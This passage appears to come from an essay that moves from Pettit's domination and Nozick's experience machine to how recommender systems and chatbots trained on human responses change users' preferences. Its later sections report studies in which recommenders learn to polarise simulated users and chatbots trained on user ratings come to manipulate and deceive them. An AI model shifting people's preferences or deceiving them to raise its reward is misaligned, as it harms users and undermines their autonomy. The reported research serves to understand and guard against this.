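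Pettit argues, however, that the dominating party must know it has the means to interfere, because without that knowledge it isn't really able to do so. If the economist believed he was running a weather model and didn't know that anyone lived in it, he would not dominate its inhabitants. An operator who had sealed the simulation so that nobody could alter it would not dominate them either, although they would be just as mistaken about their world as before. A Boltzmann brain has no operator at all. How deceived people are can therefore vary separately from how dominated they are.

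Philosophers still disagree over whether domination consists in having power or in exercising it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks that subordination, or being placed below another person in a hierarchy, is a more serious wrong than domination. As Pettit describes it, subordination requires a genuine relationship in which people register the difference in power. Nadia has no relationship with the economist and does not register his power, so he could rule her world completely without subordinating her. If that conclusion seems too lenient toward the economist, it is a reason to prefer Pettit's account for power that its targets cannot detect.

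Pettit's remedy for domination is to put a check on the power, usually through law and sometimes through social norms. People inside a perfect simulation cannot do this, because no law they pass could constrain an operator they cannot find. But people in the operator's own world could forbid him to rewrite anyone's values and inspect his computer to make sure he doesn't. Nadia would then be less at his mercy, even if she didn't know that he, the law or the inspectors existed.

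## The experience machine and harm that is never noticed

An inspector who stops the operator from rewriting Nadia's values protects her from a change she would never have noticed, but it isn't obvious that he protects her from harm. Suppose the new values would have left her just as cheerful. According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad, so the rewriting would not have made her life worse. The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine whose users do not know they are using it.

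### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years, and goes back in. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Nozick asks whether we would plug in for life. He expects us to refuse, and gives three reasons:

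- We want to really write the novel or make the friend, and not merely feel as if we had.
- We care what kind of people we are. Nozick calls someone in the tank an "indeterminate blob" and denies that a person who has spent years there is brave, kind or witty, or the opposite.
- We want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people can build.

Nozick then imagines further machines to make up for what the first one lacks. Before we entered the tank, a transformation machine would make us as brave or witty as we liked. A result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. He finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

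The user of Nozick's experience machine chooses to enter it and picks her own experiences, unlike most people under hidden influence, who haven't asked for it. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody needs her to stay outside. If her life in the machine is bad, it is not because someone has mistreated her.

### The argument against hedonism

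Philosophers usually draw an argument like this from the machine:

1. If hedonism is true, a life that feels better from the inside is better for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better from the inside than an ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for a person than an ordinary life.
4. Life in the machine would not be better for her.
5. Therefore hedonism is false.

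The second premise depends on the user not knowing where she is. If she remembered the tank, she might feel lonely among her imaginary friends and embarrassed by her imaginary prizes. A hedonist could then agree that her life was going badly and blame those feelings. Nozick has her forget the tank so that nothing spoils her pleasure.

The fourth premise relies on people's refusal to plug in, but refusal alone doesn't establish it, since people can want things that are not good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse because contact with reality is good for them whether or not they enjoy it. A better explanation for the refusals would weaken the argument, but for decades few philosophers looked for one. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead,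 long live the experience machine!*, names 28 authors who wrote as if the machine had refuted hedonism or the wider family of theories on which only mental states matter.

### Testing the refusals

Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Some were not really answering Nozick's question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% thought leaving the machine every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could accept.

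De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the thought experiment. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. Only 13% chose to leave when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only half did when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a further test, De Brigard told participants only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

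If people refuse the machine because they value reality, more of them should want to leave it. De Brigard attributes their reluctance to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% swapped when they had the chance. In 2018, Florian Cova and colleagues replicated De Brigard's main result in a project that covered 40 experiments in philosophy.

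Preferring to stay is not always irrational, though. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who left De Brigard's machine would lose every friend and have to start again among strangers. Smith tested a varied group of people in two countries, stressed that leaving would mean beginning a new life, and found that 71% chose to stay. He also tried a version in which reality would contain a copy of everyone and everything they knew. Weijers accepts that Smith's results may explain much of the apparent bias, but thinks some of it remains. Smith also doubted that surveys can settle the matter, because ticking a box is nothing like facing the decision. This difference may be an advantage, since people who don't face the decision can judge it more calmly.

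Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris. Boris has just learned that someone has been switching him between reality and an experience machine all his life without his noticing. He has spent half his time in each but had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. Of 77 students, 54.5% said the machine would be best for him. Weijers had changed Nozick's story in stages. Removing distracting details raised the share who chose the machine by about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added about 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added about 12 more. He concluded that the Boris story provides no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

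In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. Only 29% of their participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their general functioning. Pills are more familiar than the machine, which may account for some of the difference. But the experience pill also lets its user keep perceiving the real world. She still sees her real friends, even if her feelings no longer fit what happens to her. People may mind this less than losing touch with the world altogether.

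Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against some philosophers' claim that irrelevant details in such stories would not mislead trained experts. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people had resisted or embellished the story. Some of the philosophers wrote that they could not abandon their families, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

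In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked whether people care about reality or about the people in it. He offered 140 Americans a hypothetical permanent place in a machine with far more enjoyable experiences, no illness, and improved copies of their favourite people, but no one real. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68% of them said they should accept. Weijers concludes that reality matters less to people than their relationships do.

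These figures fit more than one explanation. A hedonist would expect more people to enter the machine with everyone gone, because life outside would be lonelier. But some people may have refused the first offer because they wanted to keep their real families, even though they would never have felt the loss. If so, they care about something beyond their own experience, and that counts against hedonism as much as a love of reality would.

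### What status quo bias leaves unexplained

In Weijers's thought experiment, Boris has to choose between a real life and a far more enjoyable one in the machine. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could think reality was good for Boris and still advise him to choose the machine for the pleasure. De Brigard's figures suggest that many people weigh reality against pleasure in this way, since 87% would stay in the machine if their real life was in prison, but only 50% would stay if it was in Monaco.

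Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In this version, Boris had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, his best experiences were evenly divided between them, and the machine would never fail. Of 81 online participants, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Status quo bias cannot easily explain this result, because Boris is equally familiar with both lives.

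The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Cosker-Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious objection is that Boris did not have to give up anything for reality, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters has a reason to choose it. The experiment shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but not how much. Weijers's version suggests that about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life.

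De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals by status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. But they know it is virtual, and the characters they meet there are often controlled by other people. Their satisfaction is good evidence that a virtual life can be worth living, but little evidence about whether being deceived harms a person.

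### Betrayals that nobody discovers

People can be deceived about most of what they care about without any machine. In 1989, Nozick asked readers to imagine that their child becomes a proud artist whose critics snicker behind her back, whose partner has secret affairs, and whose children detest her. She never finds out and is happy, but few parents would want this life for their child.

Shelly Kagan gave a similar example in 1994. A businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Another man has a life that feels exactly the same, and his family really does love him. The deceived man seems worse off, although hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good.

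In his 1970 essay *Death*, Thomas Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel thinks this is bad for the man, and not only because he would be miserable if he found out. Discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so the betrayal was already bad before we discovered it.

Hedonists reply that what never enters a person's experience cannot make his life worse for him, and they offer several explanations for why it seems to. Readers of these stories know what the victim doesn't, and may feel the humiliation he is spared. In ordinary life, betrayals are often discovered, or at least make friends colder, so people learn to dread the betrayal itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral judgements interfere when people compare a real life with one in the machine that feels identical,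 because only the real life benefits anyone else. Kagan himself suggested that the businessman may have a worse life without being worse off, since how well off someone is depends on the state of his own mind and body.

Ordinary opinion doesn't settle the dispute. Weijers has asked people whether an event can affect how well their life goes if they never experience any of its effects. He reports that they answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their back.

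The hedonists' explanations show how people might come to think that undiscovered betrayal is harmful even if it isn't, but they don't show that it is harmless. Denying the harm also commits hedonists to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Suppose a woman ends a secret affair for her husband's sake, and he would have been equally happy if she had continued it. A hedonist has to say that she has done nothing for him.

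If Nagel is right, a hidden fact probably harms a person more when it undermines more of what they value. The businessman has built his life around a love that doesn't exist, whereas Anna really does have her salad and her good health. She is mistaken mainly about how she came to like salad, so even someone who believes in unnoticed harm could think the cafeteria harmed her very little.

### Wrongs without harm

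Harming someone leaves her worse off, while wronging her violates a claim she has on other people. The electromagnetic storm that changed Natalie's values may have harmed her, but nobody wronged her. Someone can also be wronged without being harmed.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet, brings his own sheets and leaves no trace, and you never find out. He has done you no harm, but Ripstein thinks he has wronged you, because it was up to you who used your house and for what.

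A hedonist could answer that a rule against entering other people's houses is useful because most intruders steal things or frighten people. On that view, the man did nothing worse than break a useful rule, but most homeowners would think he had also done something to them.

If people have a similar claim over their minds, an operator who rewrites Nadia's values wrongs her even if she stays just as cheerful, and the manager may have wronged Anna even though she is healthier. The comparison has limits, because we normally need permission to enter someone's house but change one another's minds all day without asking. Anyone who compares manipulation to trespass still has to say which influences count as trespass. Replacing a person's values while she sleeps is very like burglary, while moving the salad to the front of a counter is more like putting a tempting display in a shop window.

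### Installed desires

In Nozick's basic story, the user's desires stay the same and the machine only seems to satisfy them. A manipulator can instead secretly change what a person wants and leave the world as it is. This is a problem for the view, a leading alternative to hedonism, that a person's life goes better the more of her desires are actually satisfied.

Desire theories handle the earlier examples well. Most people want to write a novel, not just to think they have written one, so the machine would leave that desire unsatisfied. The businessman wants his family to love him, and they don't. The minority who would gladly enter the machine are a harder case, because desire theories imply that their lives would be better inside it, although most people doubt that such a life is a good one. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common belief that the machine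 poses no problem for desire theories.

Now suppose the businessman's family get tired of pretending and hire the people who brainwashed Beth to secretly remove his wish to be loved. He is left wanting only to make money, which he does very well, so all his remaining desires are satisfied. A simple desire theory implies that his family have repaired the harm they did him, but they seem instead to have harmed him again.

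Nagel describes a similar loss that is nobody's fault. An intelligent man suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a carer satisfies the few desires he still has. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind.

The desires the businessman had before are not a reliable standard for judging his life, because people outgrow their desires. A woman of forty is no worse off for never having become the ballerina she wanted to be at six. An earlier manipulator may also have produced the businessman's earlier desires.

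Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that we should count people's preferences about their lives as a whole. He imagined someone offering to get you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for it, and that person would supply as much as you needed for the rest of your life. If we count desires one by one, the addiction looks like a benefit, because you would have thousands of strong desires and satisfy each one promptly. Most people would still prefer a life without it. But anyone who can create a craving may also be able to create a preference for a life devoted to it, just as Beth's brainwashers left her approving of her new values.

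Other philosophers would count only the desires that people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, including how they came by their present desires. This would rule out desires that depend on a mistake, but Beth's love of philosophy may not depend on one. She could read the brainwashers' notes, be furious with her dean, and still want to do philosophy.

Desire theorists who exclude installed desires altogether would need to settle which origins disqualify a desire, which philosophers of autonomy still dispute. They would also have to say that taking away Beth's books does her no harm, although philosophy is now what she lives for. Installing a desire can give a person something to lose, even if she would have been no worse off had she never had the desire.

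Nozick did not want to measure a good life by desires. He wrote that a connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If friendship and knowledge are also good for people regardless of what they want, the businessman's family cannot make up for his loss by changing his desires.

But someone has to draw up a list of such goods and defend it to contented people who disagree. A list may also overlook some changes. If the brainwashers had replaced Beth's love of philosophy with an equal love of music, she might have just as many good things as before. Anyone who still objected could say, as Ripstein does, that the brainwashers wronged her without harming her. Hedonists don't need a list, but they have to count installed contentment at full value, which could make Nagel's patient better off than he was before his injury.

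### Feeds compared with the machine

Several writers have compared Nozick's machine with personalised feeds, the posts, videos or films that a recommender system chooses for each user. Brincker (2021), in *Disoriented and alone in the "experience machine"*, uses the history of Netflix to make the comparison. Until 2015, the company showed viewers both a film's average rating and a prediction of their own rating. It then dropped the average. The remaining stars looked like other people's opinions but were predictions about the individual viewer. In 2017, Netflix replaced them with a percentage "match", and in 2018 it deleted viewers' written reviews.

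Netflix also started choosing which picture to use to advertise a film to each viewer. It offered Stacia L. Brown, a Black writer, the film *Like Father* with a picture of two Black actors who, she estimated, were on screen for about ten minutes. The stars were Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. Netflix said that it chose pictures based on people's viewing history and did not ask about their race.

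Brincker worries mainly that viewers can no longer tell which parts of what they see are the same for everyone. Nozick also found it distressing that each user of his machine would be alone in a private illusion, although he thought a shared illusion would still be objectionable. Brincker imagines Netflix going further and making several versions of a film, with different actors in the lead for different audiences. Viewers who rarely see people like themselves on screen might be pleased to see one in the lead. But part of the value of such a film is that other people watch it too, and viewers could lose this without noticing. The comparison with Nozick's machine is strongest here, because the film would feel the same to viewers whether or not anyone else had seen it.

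The comparison fails in other ways. Brincker acknowledges that once people press play, they see the same film as everyone else. On social media they can meet real people, make friends and learn true things. They know they are using an app, and they can close it and ask a friend what she sees on hers. Nozick's user can do none of this while she is in the tank. Feeds also aren't always pleasant, because a system that rewards viewing time may show people things that horrify them.

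Nozick's story also concerns one person's choice about her own life. Frischmann and Selinger point this out in *Why a commitment to pluralism should limit how humanity is reengineered*, where they use the machine to think about the digital world. Feeds reach many people at once, so they may damage things people can only have together, such as films that everyone has seen and can argue about.

*The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms* (Brusseau, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of recommender system. One identifies a user's core preferences and keeps satisfying them, which Brusseau associates with euphoria and authenticity. The other provokes unfamiliar interests, which he associates with the freedom to become someone new. The first kind resembles the experience machine, while the second is closer to Nozick's transformation machine.

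It is doubtful that new interests make people freer if they don't know where those interests came from. Anna's cafeteria gave her an unfamiliar interest too, but she did not choose it. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems can make it easier or harder for people to be authentic, and that authenticity depends partly on understanding oneself. He favours systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. An explanation could help Anna even if she kept her new taste, because she would at least know how she had acquired it.

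People can leave a feed, which is the clearest difference from Nozick's tank, but this protects them less if the feed has changed what they want. Someone who closes the feed returns to a world she shares with others, but she keeps her new tastes, and they may affect whether she opens it again.

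## How systems trained on human responses can change preferences

A feed can change what its users want even if none of its engineers meant it to. The change can come from how the software picks posts or from what it learns when people react to them. Platforms have publicly described much of this process, but someone scrolling through a feed sees only the resulting posts.

### How a post reaches the screen

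Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A typical system works in four stages:

1. **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or mark them for a lower place later on.
2. **Candidate selection.** A quick, rough model cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. Where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates are mainly new posts from those accounts.
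3. **Scoring.** A slower model predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, comment on or share each candidate. A formula turns the predictions into one number, and the system sorts the items by it.
4. **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the list as a whole, for example so that one account doesn't fill the screen. As the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out, variety may cost some engagement today but keep people coming back.

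Brown quotes a simplified version of the scoring formula:

> Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time)
> − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

Here Pr(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and dwell time is how long she spends looking at it. The first four terms reward engagement and the last three penalise posts that are probably bad. Real formulas have many more terms, and each platform sets its own weights.

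Suppose a system gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and that a pottery video and a video of a furious argument would hold a user's attention for equally long. She has a 30% chance of liking the pottery video, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it, so it scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. For the argument, the chances are 10%, 10% and 5%, so it scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.90. The argument ranks higher, even though she is three times as likely to like the pottery video, because comments and shares count for more. If the system also predicts a 5% chance that the argument is clickbait, it subtracts 0.50, which lowers the argument's score to 0.40 and puts the pottery video first.

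Platforms still use this design. X published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X says a model adapted from the language model Grok-1 predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. A version released in May includes a pipeline that people can run from end to end (X, 2026).

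Some people who work on such systems object to describing them as machines for engagement. In Lawfare, a group that includes several Instagram employees argues that ranking also uses signals such as how recent a post is and how users answer surveys. They have an interest in saying so, but the penalties in the formula support their claim. However, survey answers are also human responses, so a system that learned from them could also raise its score by changing the people who answer.

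### Learning from the reaction

The platform records whether the user clicks, comments or scrolls past a post. Engineers train the predictors on records like these, so today's feed helps produce the data used to build later feeds.

Click records are hard to interpret because different causes could produce the same clicks. If a user clicks on more arguments this year than last year, the system may have learned something about her, she may have changed, or the system may have taught her to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin (2022) distinguish these three possibilities in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

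Clicks are also weak evidence of which tastes people approve of having. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He might have enjoyed the second video, watched it because he hated it, or looked up because his spouse was talking to him. A system that goes by viewing time will show him more videos like it in all three cases.

The people who make the posts also adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A user may therefore see more anger in her feed and get used to it, even though the formula that ranks her posts has not changed.

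### Side effects and incentives

A radio station that plays the same song every hour will make some listeners fond of the song. Their fondness is a side effect if the station gains nothing from it. But if listeners who grow fond of the song tune in for longer, managers who want higher ratings have an incentive to change people's tastes.

For trained software, the counterpart of ratings is whatever the training rewards. Carroll and colleagues (2023) look for incentives to influence a user's preferences by checking whether a causal diagram contains a path from the system's choices, through those preferences, to the system's reward.

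It is hard to design a recommender without such a path. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Their next clicks therefore depend on interests that the system cannot observe and that its earlier recommendations may have shaped. Engineers could withhold the results of past recommendations from the system, but then it could not learn from them.

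Whether training leads a system to change users' preferences depends partly on how far into the future it counts results. A system trained to maximise the next click is not rewarded for changing a user's tastes in a way that brings more clicks next month. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, can reward a system for total engagement over a long series of recommendations. Teams at YouTube and Meta, among others, have applied it to recommender systems.

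The scoring formula alone may not show whether a system is optimised for long-term effects. Thorburn and colleagues note that some companies let an algorithm choose the formula's weights to raise one overall measure, such as how many users return. Each prediction then concerns a single post, but the weights may come to favour posts that change people so that they return more often.

### Ten rounds of videos

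Imagine a viewer, Ines, whose feed shows her one video at a time. Her probability of clicking on a craft video is always 0.60. Her probability of clicking on an outrage video starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.10 after each one the feed shows her, up to 0.90.

A system that maximises the next click always shows her crafts and can expect 6.0 clicks in ten rounds. Here is how that compares with showing her nothing but outrage:

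| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on outrage | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total clicks so far, outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Total clicks so far, crafts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The outrage feed falls behind at first, draws level in the fifth round and leads from the sixth. Its expected total over ten rounds is 7.5 clicks, and no mixture of the two kinds of video does better. A system that plans ten rounds ahead therefore has an incentive to give Ines a taste for outrage, even though nobody told it to.

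Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a system acts on such an incentive by asking what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Ines's chance of clicking on outrage would then stay at 0.40, and the planning system would show her crafts. It actually shows her outrage, so it is exploiting its influence on her.

The next-click system has no such incentive, but it can still do harm by enlarging and sustaining a change in preferences that something else started. Suppose friends send Ines three outrage videos, which affect her just as the feed's would. Her probability of clicking on the next one rises to 0.70, so the system switches to outrage videos and keeps showing them until the probability reaches 0.90.

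It is also unclear which total should count. The figure of 7.5 uses the probabilities Ines has in each round. If we use her initial probabilities throughout, ten outrage videos are worth 4.0 and ten craft videos are worth 6.0. If we use her final probabilities after the outrage feed, the outrage videos are worth 9.0 and the craft videos are still worth 6.0. Ines would be sorry to get the outrage feed in the first round but glad of it by the tenth.

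### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers usually treat a problem like Ines's feed as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves from one state to another. The probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the action. Engineers look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The rule for calculating the reward stays the same throughout.

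Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward depend on a preference state that the system's actions can alter. Their model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to the new states s′ and θ′.
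- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as a person in state θ would judge it.

For Ines, θ is the number of outrage videos she has seen, capped at five. Showing her a craft video is worth 0.60 and does not change θ. Showing her an outrage video is worth 0.40 + 0.10θ and raises θ by one, up to the cap. If θ is 0 or 1, she prefers an endless supply of craft videos, and if it is 3 or more, she prefers endless outrage videos. No policy is best according to every preference state she could reach. The 2024 paper calls such a problem normatively ambiguous.

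In the paper's example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 today, but at +100 once they had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time should convert him if it has at least three rounds, because two or more ratings of +100 would then outweigh the first −100.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether that is bad. If the outrage videos were instead guitar lessons, which Ines found dull at first and came to love, every number would stay the same, but most people would then want the system to change her. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable.

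### Why no objective settles the matter

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that a designer might give a system. They differ mainly in which preferences they use to judge what the system does:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has in each round | Rewards changing her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
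| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Holds her to them, and may still change her |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has in each round, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one round at a time | Still permits some influence, and makes the system less capable |
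| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | May permit nothing except inaction |

Real-time and final reward both favour the outrage feed. If Ines would have kept watching crafts without the system, and her tastes would have stayed the same, then initial reward, natural shifts, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD would all keep her on crafts. They would also keep her from ever taking a guitar lesson, because the numbers in the guitar case are identical to those in the outrage case. Privileged reward could recommend the lessons and reject the outrage, but only because the designers had already decided which taste was better.

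Final reward resembles the way developers usually train chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her avoid unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. She would go back to eating fast food without guilt and be pleased with the assistant, although she would have been horrified at the start to learn that this would happen.

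An AI system that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences can still have reason to influence them. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he turns out to hate. Because his original preferences still favour poetry, the assistant keeps encouraging him. A therapy chatbot with the same objective would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought in someone who started with them and would otherwise have come to question them.

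ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if, in every preference state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for one state without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, but it rules out a change that the person would object to in even one state, including a change they would be grateful for in every other. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

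Limiting how far ahead a system plans might seem simpler than choosing among preferences, and it works in Ines's case. The system shows her crafts if it plans four rounds ahead, but outrage if it plans six. The paper proves a related result for simple cases with two preference states, where a person who enters the second can't return to the first. If the second state offers a higher average reward in the long run, a system that adds up real-time rewards will cause the change to that state once it plans far enough ahead.

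But a short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less later, so avoiding it can increase reward only over a longer horizon. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The right horizon depends on whether the harm from an influence later lowers the reward. In Ines's case it never does, because she clicks more and more.

The model assumes that we know how each preference state rates each outcome and how actions change those states, but in practice a designer would have to estimate both. It also assumes that a system has the option of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something. The model can't directly represent what a person thinks of a change in her own preferences, such as a second-order preference to like guitar music. So even with perfect information, a designer would have to decide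 which changes are acceptable.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers have also tested whether systems learn to change preferences when nothing prevents it. The best-known experiments are several years old and used simulated people.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented tastes as directions on a circle. Its simulated users started with similar tastes and tended to drift towards the tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

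A system trained by reinforcement learning changed users' preferences. It scored 7.49 for engagement over ten rounds, compared with 5.71 for a system that considered only the next choice. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the first system scored lower, at −0.08 compared with 1.99. The next-choice system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

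The researchers then rewarded a system for choosing items that users would also have liked with their initial preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed "naturally", meaning under a recommender that picked items at random. The system's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. Ashton and Franklin think the idea is promising but the definition is poor, partly because some users welcome the changes a feed causes. Calling a random feed natural is also odd, since nobody's tastes develop that way.

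The study found a problem with detecting such shifts from clicks. The researchers built a model of the users from records of what they had seen and chosen, and used it to evaluate the unpenalised system. The model estimated that system's score by users' initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. Although the estimates still ranked the penalised system higher, they made the unpenalised one look safer than it was.

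Kasirzadeh and Evans studied political opinions. In each run, their system made 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strong left-winger, for example, clicked on left-wing articles with a probability of 0.40 and on the others with a probability of 0.10. Each time the system recommended an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from her own side. The researchers based this effect, in simplified form, on studies of real social media users.

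The system learned a strategy with three phases. It first tried out articles to find out which side the user was on. It then mostly recommended articles from the other side, which she rarely clicked on but which made her more partisan. In the second half of the run, it mostly recommended articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and for users it had not encountered in training. It did not try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it could not change.

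A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first third of the run and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though it offered little advantage. The result is also mildly encouraging, because a company that ruled out such a strategy might lose very little.

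Sparr (2022) studied deliberate influence in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, training one simulated recommender to polarise its users and another to depolarise them. He stresses that his thesis does not show that anyone is doing this, or even that current methods make it possible.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives users a strategy too, modeling people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. It draws on surveys in which users report choosing content strategically, and on a psychological theory that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. If Ines's taste for outrage faded whenever she stopped watching, she could protect herself by taking a break. But she would first have to notice the drift and dislike it, and by the tenth round she might do neither.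 The theory also assumes that people have a baseline to return to, which is doubtful for someone who has been using feeds since childhood.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbots can learn from users' approval much as feeds learn from clicks. Developers have mostly trained language models on the judgements of paid annotators, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the possible effects of training on such ratings.

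One language model played the users, and another was trained to produce more of the replies these users approved of and fewer of those they disliked. The second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations, but it began to behave badly within a few rounds of the new training.

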